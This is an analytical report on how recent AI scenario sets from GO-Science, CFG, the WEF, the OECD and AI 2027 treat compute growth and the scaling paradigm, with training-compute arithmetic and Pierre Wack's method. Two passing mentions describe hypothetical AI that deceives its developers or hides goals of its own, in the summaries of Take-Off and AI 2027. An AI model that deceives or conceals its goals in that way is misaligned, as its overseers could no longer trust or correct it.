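# Technical Paradigm and Compute Growth as Background Assumptions in AI Scenarios

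## How scenarios are built, and what compute and paradigm mean

A scenario describes how the world might look at some later date and the events that could lead there. In recent years governments, think tanks and research groups have written many scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), often set around 2030. These usually differ over who controls the most advanced systems, how safe those systems are, how widely people use them and how quickly they improve. They also depend on two technical questions, which the writers often answer without mentioning them. The first is whether the present way of building AI will keep producing better systems as developers use more computing power. The second is whether developers will keep getting the money, chips and electricity they need.

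### What a scenario set is for

Planners write scenarios in sets of contrasting descriptions of the future, so that people can test a plan against all of them. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials, has published two sets about AI. The newer one, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has five scenarios, ranging from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and hides goals of its own. GO-Science wants departments to test a draft policy against all five and note where it fails. It gives no probabilities and expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios. It also leaves out any new UK government action, because officials can't test a policy against a scenario that already includes one.

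A forecast, unlike a scenario, predicts what will happen. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* is an example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, wrote the study on commission from Google DeepMind. Its researchers extrapolated past growth in computing power, spending and test scores, and projected training clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2030. They considered six reasons the trends might not continue, found none decisive, and called the extrapolation a strong baseline prediction. Anyone will be able to check it in 2030. Slow Burn can't be refuted that way because nobody claimed it would happen. A scenario fails if it is incoherent or if the planner learns nothing from it.

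GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for officials, explains a further difference. Forecasters can vary an input such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but they hold fixed their view of how the system operates, and that view becomes less reliable over longer periods. Epoch AI's fitted lines have this limitation. Changing the growth rate changes the projection for 2030, but the lines don't account for the possibility that developers change how they build AI, so Epoch AI has to address it separately as an objection.

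### From a list of uncertainties to five stories

In the toolkit's method, participants first list everything that might drive change in their field and chart each driver by how important and how certain it is. Drivers that are important but fairly certain, which planners call predetermined elements, go into the background of every scenario. The important and uncertain drivers are the critical uncertainties, which vary between scenarios. Each critical uncertainty becomes an axis, a variable that runs between two opposite outcomes and whose values distinguish the scenarios in a set. In the simplest version, the planner picks two independent axes and crosses them to get four scenarios.

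AI has too many critical uncertainties for a short scenario-building procedure. GO-Science used a longer one for *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which it wrote in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. Desk research and workshops produced 27 uncertainties, including compute constraints, self-improving AI and the level of conflict in the world. The team grouped these into five clusters: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.

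It then described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030 for each of the five. For capability, the low end was gradual improvement in systems that respond when called and work under human oversight. The high end was a first artificial general intelligence, able to act without human input, improve itself and set its own goals.

Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. The team checked each outcome against every outcome on the other axes, 40 pairings in all, and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to narrow these to five, and the narratives were written only after that. GO-Science concedes that its two-ended axes are an "unrealistically binary simplification", and the writers restored some gradation at the end by scoring the scenarios out of 5 on each axis. AI 'Wild West', for instance, scores 3 on capability, 5 on openness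 of access, 2 on safety, 3 on use and 2 on global cooperation.

For the 2026 set, GO-Science kept the procedure's framework but split labour displacement from use, giving six axes in total. It also moved constraints such as compute from the access axis to the capability axis. The ends of each axis are relative, so a score of 1 on capability in the new set still means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

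The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did something similar in 2025 with yes-or-no questions in place of scales. It cut an initial 25 parameters to nine, which allow 512 combinations, then discarded some combinations and grouped the rest into roughly ten types. Core parameters had to sit in the middle of the causal chain, so CFG excluded exhaustion of training data, a global economic crisis and the easing of chip shortages as too far upstream. This reasoning is sound, since parameters that cause one another don't vary independently. But it means that planners don't vary the technical and financial conditions of AI progress, which appear, if at all, as explanations within a scenario.

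### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI systems. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The counts are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

An AI system of the current kind is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training is the process that sets them. In the first and best-known stage, a language model reads a piece of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one). The computer then works out how to nudge every parameter so that the error shrinks, and the process repeats, trillions of times. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter per token,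 two for the prediction and four for working out the correction. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip from 2022 onwards, performs about 10^15 operations a second. One H100 would need about 190 years to complete a training run of 6 × 10^24 operations, so developers connect thousands of chips.

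Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the finished model. It needs only the prediction part of the calculation, so a 1,000-token answer from the same invented model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 30 billion such answers would match the training compute. That is about 38 answers for each of the 800 million people who, according to GO-Science, were using ChatGPT each week in late 2025. A developer trains a model once but runs inference for as long as people use it. Epoch AI estimates that training and inference take up comparable shares of compute.

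Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems of the day, has needed so much compute because larger networks trained on more text have generally performed better. The relationship is regular enough that researchers fit curves to it, called scaling laws. Training compute grows with the product of parameters and tokens, so doubling both quadruples it. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's extrapolation for 2030 is 10^29 FLOP, two hundred times as much. The largest known data centre in late 2026 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and would need about two years at full speed for a run of that size.

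A FLOP count is still a rough measure, because chips also have to hold the model in memory and pass data to one another, and for inference these often matter more than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings, reports that the capacity to run AI agents, accounting for memory and communication, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Three inputs and the money behind them

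The three inputs to AI capability are compute, data and algorithms. Algorithms are the methods that determine how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute and data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, has recent figures for compute. GO-Science and CFG supply the other figures.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5× | Epoch AI |
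| Cost of training | 3.5× | Epoch AI |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | Epoch AI |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI |
| Size of frontier training datasets | 2.7× | GO-Science |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3× | CFG |

The first three rows are roughly consistent. Developers can buy more compute by spending more or by getting more for each dollar, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. The periods don't match exactly, so this decomposition is rough, but it suggests that about three quarters of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) has come from bigger budgets and a quarter from better chips. With flat budgets, compute per training run would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

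The fourth row is less straightforward, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of new chips. That can continue only while the leading developers take a rising share of the world's compute. Their share can still rise, since most AI compute goes elsewhere. Once it can rise no further, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend much more directly on total chip production.

The money for AI compute comes from investors, customers and the large cloud companies that build most of the data centres. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Capital expenditure on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year.

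Data is harder to buy. GO-Science thinks that public text written by humans may run out before 2030, while Epoch AI thinks it will last until at least 2027. Both point to substitutes, such as synthetic data (text that models themselves generate). Algorithmic efficiency, finally, is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so a threefold gain means that next year's developer can match this year's model with a third of the compute. CFG multiplies this threefold gain by the growth in compute, which it puts at 4 to 5 times a year, and calls the result a 12- to 15-fold "effective capability gain" each year. The multiplication is reasonable, but the label is misleading because it describes growth in effective input, which is no reason to expect a model 12 times better at anything in particular.

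### What counts as a paradigm

Writers on AI use "paradigm" loosely. GO-Science, in its 2026 evidence annex, describes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as a new paradigm. It also considers a "major paradigmatic change" that might mean replacing the basic design of today's networks. These changes differ greatly in size. It helps to define a paradigm as the dominant recipe for building advanced AI and to divide that recipe into four parts.

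- **Architecture** is the design of the network. Today that is nearly always some version of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which weighs each token against the others around it.
- **Learning method** is the signal that adjusts the parameters. Developers begin with next-token prediction, or pretraining, and follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked.
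- **Data** is what the model learns from: mostly human text at first, with a growing share of synthetic text and of practice problems that a computer can mark.
- **How compute is spent** is the division between pretraining, later training and inference.

Reasoning models kept the transformer architecture but changed the other three parts of the recipe. They relied more on reinforcement learning, needed less human text for that stage, and shifted compute towards inference. GO-Science lists as a weakness that current systems have no natural way to keep learning after deployment. Fixing this would change the learning method, perhaps without changing the architecture, and would also blur the line between training and inference. Buying more chips is scaling, because it changes no part of the recipe. The boundary between scaling and a new paradigm isn't sharp, since the yearly gains in algorithmic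 efficiency come from many small adjustments to all four parts, and people will disagree about when these add up to a new paradigm.

### Two ways for progress to slow

These terms separate the question of how AI systems are built from the question of how much compute is available. Scenario writers often combine the two. In Slow Burn, for example, GO-Science attributes the slowdown after 2028 to compute constraints, the limits of current architectures and a lack of good data.

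Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory spends $10 billion training a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor, and neither testers nor customers can tell the two apart. The laboratory's parent company is rich and its rivals are still building clusters, so it keeps ordering new ones anyway. Compute continues to grow several-fold a year while capability barely improves.

Suppose instead that the 2028 model is as good as its makers hoped. That autumn a large lender to data-centre builders fails, credit becomes scarce, and work stops on half-finished sites. The laboratory knows what to do next but can't pay for it. If its training budget stays flat for two years, cheaper chips give it about 2.2 times the compute, compared with 25 times if the trend since 2020 had continued.

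A stalled paradigm and a slowdown in compute growth can cause each other, because disappointing models scare off investors and researchers need compute to test new ideas. Early news coverage would be much the same in both cases, but the difference matters to planners because the recoveries would differ. If the paradigm stalls while chips are plentiful, whoever finds a better method can scale it up almost at once, so the slowdown could end abruptly. If compute is the constraint, the method already exists and progress depends on financing and construction. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so this recovery would be visible well in advance.

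## What recent scenario sets assume about scaling

Scenario writers vary widely in how much they say about why AI progress slows or continues. Most assume that the current approach will keep producing better systems as developers add compute (the scaling premise) and that compute will keep growing (the compute premise).

### Four ways to treat a premise

Some scenario sets vary the rate of compute growth, with fast growth in some scenarios and slow growth in others, so a reader can compare the two while other conditions stay roughly the same. Other sets state one assumption about compute growth and keep it throughout. A reader who disagrees with that assumption can work out what would change, but won't find a scenario in which it fails.

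If writers *fold* the scaling premise into a broader axis, usually the speed of progress, compute differs between scenarios only as a possible cause of their positions on that axis. A slow scenario might include a chip shortage, a ceiling on what scaling can achieve, or both, but its position shows only that progress is slow. The premise is *absent* if writers neither state it nor vary it, so readers have to guess it from the story.

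It makes sense to fix a premise across scenarios if it is predetermined and to vary it if it is a critical uncertainty. Folding it into another assumption fits neither case, because the writers think the premise uncertain enough to change but never change it on its own.

### Six sets compared

None of the six scenario sets below has a separate axis for the technical paradigm or compute growth. The clearest example of a set that holds both fixed is *AI 2027* (April 2025), a month-by-month story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. One of them, Romeo Dean, expected in a separate compute forecast that the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25 times a year, or tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, while the leading company's share rose to between 15% and 20%. The story has two endings, which diverge over whether the leading company slows down once its researchers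 find evidence that its AI is deceiving them. The chips and methods are the same up to that decision. A reader who doubts the compute growth can look up the number and change it, but *AI 2027* has no version with less compute.

More often, scenario sets fold their assumptions about technical paradigm and compute into the speed of AI progress. Corporate strategy officers and other experts built the scenarios in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) by crossing AI advancement with workforce readiness. The report defines AI advancement as "the pace and scale of progress in the capability and autonomy" of the technology, and gives it two values, exponential and incremental. The definition does not cover what determines the pace. The exponential scenarios do mention investment. In Supercharged Progress, AI capital expenditure passes $1.3 trillion over 2025–2030,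 and in The Age of Displacement, rising capital commitments make AI much easier to deploy. The summaries of the incremental scenarios simply start from "gradual" or "steady" progress.

The World Economic Forum tracks capability by the average score of the top five models on MMMU, a test with questions that combine text and images. The baseline is already 84.2 out of 100, which leaves little room to distinguish exponential progress from incremental progress.

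*The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in July 2025, varies its scenarios mainly by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI, and by how fast AI progresses. Progress is fast if "AI-automated research drives rapid capability growth" and gradual if it plateaus. Each scenario opens with a list of baseline assumptions. In Plateau, capabilities "hit a hard ceiling" despite massive increases in compute, and investors then stop funding new training facilities, partly because of geopolitical tension. The scenario explicitly drops two assumptions, that more compute brings more capability and that compute keeps growing. In Big AI, by contrast, computing power becomes "the key that unlocks progress".

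Plateau also comes closest of any scenario in these sets to varying the scaling premise. In 2027 an invented company, FrontierAI, starts a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending the new system is only slightly more reliable than the old one, and AI shares collapse. In the other, the same run produces an agent that works consistently over long tasks, and the leading chipmaker's shares rise by 20%. The endings are identical up to the result of the run, so they amount to a controlled comparison. But the Centre for Future Generations uses it to set up a story about the misuse of open-weight models and doesn't list returns to scale among its variables. The second ending is also hard to reconcile with the "hard ceiling" that the scenario assumes. And since FrontierAI changes its training method in the same run, it is unclear whether the compute or the new method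 made the difference.

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios that differ mainly in the pace of progress: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. It lists possible causes for each.

In its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science included the scaling premise under capability, where it asked how quickly performance would increase. It noted that the most capable future systems might not share the architecture or training data of today's language models, but it did not give this possibility its own axis. It included compute in the axis for ownership and access, under the question "What constraints are there on the availability of AI systems?", but moved compute out of that axis in the 2026 revision.

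| Set | What separates the scenarios | Scaling premise | Compute premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, written in 2023 | Capability, access, safety, use, global cooperation | Folded into capability | Folded into access |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | One company's decision whether to slow down | Fixed | Fixed, with a numerical forecast |
| Centre for Future Generations, July 2025 | Speed, concentration | Folded into speed but stated; differs between the endings of Plateau | Folded into speed but stated |
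| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | AI advancement, workforce readiness | Close to absent | Folded into AI advancement |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD), February 2026 | Pace of progress | Folded into pace, as one of several listed causes | Folded into pace, as one of several listed causes |
| GO-Science, June 2026 | Capability, distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | Folded into capability | Folded into capability; fixed in an annex for high-adoption scenarios |

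### How the UK revision handles compute

GO-Science moved constraints into its capability axis because it saw "a more direct correlation" between them and capability. The axis now covers whether progress will be "constrained by inputs like compute, data, or algorithms", and the description of its low end begins "Constraints slow progress".

This cleared up an ambiguity in the 2023 access axis, where a low score could mean either that a few firms kept their systems to themselves or that hardware was scarce. AI Disappoints, the 2023 set's slow scenario, scored 1 on access. Its successor, Slow Burn, scores 3 in its narrative (and 2 in an annex that compares the sets), although scarce compute is one reason for its slowdown. GO-Science raised the score because open-weight systems would probably stay fairly accessible.

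The move also created an ambiguity, because "algorithms" is on the list of inputs. A low capability score can now mean either that developers are short of chips or that their methods have stopped improving, so the score doesn't show which premise failed.

Compute, data and algorithmic efficiency are now sub-headings of capability, but other parts of the compute question are elsewhere. Capital, which pays for the compute, is under distribution, and the chip supply chain, with its dependence on Taiwan, is under global cooperation. Limits on compute appear under nearly every heading in the narratives.

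Energy and compute supply matters most in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, two scenarios with the same capability score, 3. In both, rapid progress continues because developers scale existing architectures, find more efficient algorithms and improve scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks). In Augmented Growth, demand for AI exceeds what the electricity grid and data centres can supply, so organisations have to ration their use. This shortage is one reason humans stay involved in most tasks, and labour displacement scores 2. In Transformation Economy, a larger supply of energy and compute helps make an AI worker much cheaper than a human one, and displacement scores 4.

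The two scenarios have the same capability scores, but one has stable employment and the other has recession-level unemployment. Law and social attitudes account for much of this difference. Compute limits automation to some extent in both scenarios, but its supply also helps explain the difference.

The compute premise is in Annex B, as the last item in the evidence on capability. For scenarios with higher adoption and displacement, GO-Science assumes "continued exponential growth in the total computing power of the stock of AI chips", along with a worldwide acceleration of investment in computing infrastructure, exponential gains in pretraining efficiency, and AI that does a job for much less than a human would cost. It calls these conditions "highly uncertain" and recommends further modelling. Its procedure turns important, highly uncertain factors into axes, yet it keeps compute growth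 fixed. In the main text's list of limitations, GO-Science also warns that the compute, data and energy needed for widespread use could be a significant constraint in many futures.

GO-Science assumes only "a combination" of the conditions in the annex, so it's unclear which apply to which scenario. It's also unclear whether Augmented Growth, which scores 4 on adoption but 2 on displacement, is covered. The health department's version of the set, built from the three higher-capability scenarios, has the same uncertainty.

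There is also no stated growth rate. If the stock of AI chips grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, roughly the recent rate for quarterly sales, it would be about 39 times larger after four years. At a factor of 1.5 a year, it would be about five times larger. Both are exponential, but they would support very different amounts of automation.

### Several causes for one OECD slowdown

Hobbs and colleagues treat the two premises separately in their evidence chapter. One part covers whether more pretraining and reinforcement learning will keep producing gains, and another covers whether developers can keep expanding compute and data. They find that recent growth in compute and data could continue until about 2030, when electricity would begin to limit it, and add that training runs of that size also depend on investors continuing to see returns.

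Each scenario combines the premises again in a passage on how its world came about. The possible causes listed for Progress Stalls are a breakdown in the link between larger models and better performance, limits on compute and data, "a significant drop-off in AI investment", public caution, and government policy, whether or not it was meant to slow AI. According to the same passage, a purely technical stall could "coincide with high investment and broad societal acceptance". The scenario therefore covers both a world in which investors have left and one in which they are still spending heavily.

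In Progress Slows, some causes of the slowdown lead to others. Larger models bring smaller gains than developers hoped for, investors see lower returns, and developers then have less money for compute. A failure of the scaling premise could plausibly cause the compute premise to fail in this way. But the same passage mentions unforeseen bottlenecks in infrastructure, natural resources and energy, which could slow developers down even if every extra chip were still worth buying.

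The rest of the scenario fits only some of these causes. Hobbs and colleagues estimate what AI will be able to do in 2030 by assuming that each doubling in the length of task it can complete takes 30% longer than the one before, whatever the cause of the slowdown. This is reasonable for a method that is gradually running out of improvements, but a shortage of power equipment would be more likely to hold progress back for some years and then let it catch up.

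The historical comparisons also point to technical limits. The comparison for Progress Stalls is passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at around 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. For Progress Slows it is antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer after the 1960s as researchers exhausted the existing methods. Neither slowdown came from a shortage of funding or materials.

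Hobbs and colleagues wrote two variants of each scenario, eight in all, to change which abilities lead or lag. Forgetful AI, for example, is a version of Progress Continues in which memory and learning fall behind, and Simple Robots is a version of Progress Slows in which robotics does better. Where they explain a variant, the reasons concern training or research, such as developers failing to give systems the ability to keep learning. No variant distinguishes a lack of money or hardware from a failure of method. That may be the right choice for an education ministry, since it mainly needs to know which human skills AI can match.

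### What a planner loses

Suppose a government must decide in 2028 whether to sign a five-year contract for a national computing facility, and its scenario specifies only that AI progress has slowed. The right advice depends on why it slowed, which a score on a speed axis doesn't show. If chips are scarce, the contract secures something that will be hard to buy later. If larger models have stopped getting better, chips may be plentiful, and the government can probably wait for a lower price. If investors have pulled out, the main risk is that the supplier goes bankrupt partway through the contract.

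Monitoring has the same problem. GO-Science tells users to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure. To detect weakening returns, they would measure how much performance improves with each tenfold increase in compute. To detect a shortage of chips or power, they would track chip prices and waiting times for grid connections. To detect a fall in investment, they would track the borrowing costs of data-centre builders. A team that watches only benchmark scores will notice the slowdown late and won't learn its cause.

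In the UK set, Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 on capability and describe AI in 2030 almost identically, but they name different causes, which lead to different outlooks to 2040. The causes in Slow Burn are compute, architectures and data, while in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict disrupted chip supplies. After Slow Burn, GO-Science expects that transformative AI will need fundamentally new architectures, and warns that a sudden breakthrough could surprise institutions used to slow progress. After Open Frontier, it expects capabilities to keep improving, though more gradually, and to spread to more kinds of work.

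Annex A of the 2026 set merges Slow Burn and the conflict scenario into a single slow trajectory, which GO-Science says departments can use on its own. The merged version keeps the three causes from Slow Burn but leaves out the conflict. A department that used only the annex would prepare for a shortage of good ideas and data, and perhaps of chips, without considering that a war might cause the chip shortage.

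Folding also excludes some futures. In all three of the faster UK scenarios, part of the progress comes from scaling existing architectures. The set has no scenario in which current methods stall and researchers reach the same capabilities by 2030 with a different design, which might need far fewer or far more chips.

### Why writers leave the causes out

GO-Science argues that AI changes so fast that scenarios built around particular technical advances would soon be out of date, so its scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030 and how that affects people. Its own experience supports this. GO-Science warned in its 2023 set that parts of it might soon become dated, and when it returned to the set, it had to rewrite all the evidence, while the critical uncertainties stayed broadly the same.

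Technical details in the other sets have aged quickly. The World Economic Forum's most optimistic scenario put AI capital expenditure at more than $1.3 trillion over six years. By late 2026, the industry was approaching $1 trillion in a single year, according to Epoch AI. Plateau, which was meant to be the slow scenario, assumed that the largest public models of mid-2026 would take well over 10^27 FLOP to train. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though a larger one may exist because companies don't always disclose their training compute.

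The number of axes also has a practical limit. Six axes with two ends each give 64 combinations. Separate axes for scaling and compute would raise that to 256, and many of the additional combinations would be implausible or of no use to most departments. For example, the reason for a delay in the next model doesn't matter to an exam board that wants to know whether AI can write a convincing essay.

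These are good reasons not to add technical axes to a general-purpose set, but weaker reasons for leaving a premise in an annex or implicit in a score. The Centre for Future Generations stated its assumptions in a short list at the top of each scenario. A premise about the growth of computing power also doesn't go out of date the way a particular model or spending figure does. GO-Science could have stated its premise at the start of Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the two scenarios that depend on it most, without naming any products.

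## Is continued compute growth a given or an open question?

GO-Science made continued growth in AI chips a fixed condition of its high-adoption scenarios, while calling that growth highly uncertain. Whether it should have fixed that growth depends on what counts as a given. Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s, gave the best-known account of this in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* and *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*.

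### Wack's distinction

Wack used the term predetermined elements for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences haven't arrived yet. His example was heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Anyone who knows it has fallen can predict that the river will rise about two days later at Rishikesh, in the Himalayan foothills, and some days after that at cities further downstream. He contrasted such events with critical uncertainties.

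Wack's main example was oil. Shell's first scenarios combined the obvious uncertainties and gave managers a range of outcomes but no reason to act on any of them. Wack's team then compared how much oil each exporting country had in the ground with its ability to spend the proceeds at home. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but little use for more income, so it had little reason to pump faster. Indonesia, with its large population, could have spent far more but didn't have the oil. No major exporter had both large reserves and a use for the extra income. Demand kept rising in the importing countries, which couldn't switch to other fuels within a few years. The usual forecast, in which supply rose smoothly to meet demand, required exporters to act against their own interests. Wack's team concluded that a disruption was coming and that the main uncertainty was when. Between October 1973 and January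 1974, the price of oil roughly quadrupled.

Rainfall upstream is a safe premise because the rain has already fallen and nobody can send the water back before it reaches the cities. More generally, a scenario's premise is safe if its cause is already in motion and nothing can reverse it within the scenario's horizon. Shell's premise met both conditions well because a country's reserves and population hardly change in three years, whereas a company's budget can change within a day. Because the test depends on the horizon, the same premise can be a given for 2028 and an open question for 2035.

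### What is already on its way

Data centres under construction give an early indication of how much compute will be available. If a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, most of the sites that will open by late 2028 must already be under way. Their owners could still cancel them, but the more they have spent on a site, the less they save by stopping. Once the chips are installed, running them costs much less than buying them did.

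Chip deliveries have also kept growing. According to *AI scaling*, a collection of Epoch AI's recent findings, the computing power sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, slower than in the surge of 2023 but still a doubling every nine months. Shipments by Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

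Construction and orders cover about two years. After that, the case for growth through 2030 rests on whether the world could physically supply the compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examined four possible limits, conservatively estimated how much of each input would exist by 2030, and calculated the largest training run this would allow. It assumed that a single company could gather 10% to 40% of the available chips and distributed power, and that a run would last two to nine months.

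| Possible limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (calculations that must happen one after another) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

At fourfold yearly growth, a run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which the researchers judged would probably be feasible. They expected power to be the first limit and chip production the second.

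The ranges are wide, and the bottom of the multi-site power range is only a tenth of the trend figure. Even so, a run of that size, 2 × 10^28 FLOP, would be 40 times as large as Grok 4's in 2025, or a little over twofold growth a year. The study therefore strongly supports the premise that training runs can keep growing, but its support for continued fourfold annual growth is weaker.

It also leaves out whether developers will be willing to invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required. The researchers made their result conditional on that willingness and said that a full analysis of investment decisions was beyond their scope. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), the full version of the study for Google DeepMind, covers this more directly. It argues that leading developers' revenue had been growing about threefold a year and that, if this continued, revenue would pass hundreds of billions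 of dollars before 2030, enough to justify the cost of the training clusters on the trend line.

Epoch AI also answered two objections about how developers would spend the money. Companies might shift compute from training to inference, but a better-trained model makes each use of it more valuable, so the researchers expected both to grow together. More efficient algorithms might reduce the need for compute, but efficiency had improved throughout the period of compute growth, and they thought faster improvement would encourage developers to use more compute.

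These replies are plausible, but they depend on a feedback loop. Investment increases compute, more compute produces more capable systems, and the value of those systems attracts more investment. This describes well how growth has continued since about 2010. But the loop isn't a cause already in motion in Wack's sense, because investors have to decide again each year, and a disappointing year would weaken every part of the loop. Epoch AI acknowledged this by including a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

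The long record of compute growth is also some evidence that growth will continue. It is weaker evidence for the next five years than it looks, because for much of that period developers were increasing their spending from a low base. Lenders, power companies and chipmakers must also agree to an increase from $10 billion to $100 billion, whereas one company could approve an increase from $1 million to $10 million by itself.

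### The growth that would survive flat spending

On Epoch AI's recent trends, compute per training run would still double every 1.7 years if budgets stayed flat. The OECD paper's figures, which go back further, give nearly the same answer. Hobbs and colleagues report that compute per frontier training run has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, while the cost of that compute rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024. The rest of the growth came from more compute per dollar. Taking 4.2 for "more than quadrupled":

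4.2 = 2.8 × 1.5

If spending stays flat, its growth factor falls from 2.8 to 1, and compute per run grows about 1.5-fold a year, or 1.43-fold if total growth was exactly fourfold. Both rates are above the paper's direct estimate of hardware improvement, about 30% a year. Part of the gap may arise because the estimates cover different periods. Developers have also got more out of each chip, for example by storing numbers in fewer bits. According to Epoch AI, an H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but developers can repeat that gain only a few times.

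Over four years, training runs would grow 256-fold at a rate of fourfold a year, about fivefold at 1.5 times a year, and almost threefold at 1.3. If spending stayed flat, developers would still be paying record sums every year. In a bust where spending halved in a year, the largest training run developers could afford would shrink by a quarter, even with better chips.

By this calculation, only part of the premise is fairly safe. Chip designers plan their products several years ahead, so some improvement in compute per dollar up to 2030 is nearly predetermined, barring a war or similar shock to production. The rest of the growth, from 1.5-fold to fourfold, depends on budgets that companies haven't yet approved.

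### Lead times and the end of the decade

In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that spending will grow more slowly than the trend even if investors remain interested. Because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase first, then see what the resulting model earns before deciding on the next one. Each step takes longer than the last, because larger amounts of compute require slower kinds of construction.

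| What the laboratory must do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

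Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in compute investment adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The size of the delay is uncertain. In their caveats, Edelman and Ho compare an increase of 4 months per tenfold step with one of 8 months, and neither matches their headline figure of a year. They also say the effect might be weaker because investors could learn to judge a model's value before it goes on sale, companies could apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay to speed up construction. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years. Chip sales to October 2026 don't show the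 slowdown yet, though Edelman and Ho expected it to grow with the scale of the projects.

Long lead times make compute growth more certain in the near term, because the capacity that will open in 2028 is already visible. They also make later shortfalls harder to fix. If a new chip factory takes four to five years, a company that decides to build one in late 2026 won't get chips from it until about 2031. Factories already built or planned therefore largely set the upper limit on supply in 2030, while the lower limit depends on whether buyers still want the chips.

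Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more broadly in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that much of the growth in compute comes from changes that can happen only once. Developers went from spending millions of dollars on a model to billions, and could reach $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade, but after that their spending is limited by the size of the economy, which grows by about 2% a year. Chips improved unusually fast because designers adapted them to AI, and that work will eventually be finished. Researchers have also been finding the easiest improvements in algorithms. He concluded that if transformative AI did not arrive in the 2020s, progress would be much slower afterward.

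Aschenbrenner expected transformative AI before the slowdown, so his argument doesn't support a pessimistic scenario for 2030, but it does undermine any scenario in which compute keeps growing at today's rate into the 2030s. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that, without a transformative commercial success, funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050.

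The flat-spending calculation gives a similar date. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A further 10,000-fold increase would take less than seven years if compute grew fourfold a year, but about 23 years at the 1.5-fold growth expected under flat spending. If flat spending began in 2030, that increase would be complete in about 2053. Planners can reasonably assume some growth to 2030, but they can't assume the recent rate will continue to 2040, the date of GO-Science's longer outlooks.

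### How slower compute growth would delay capabilities

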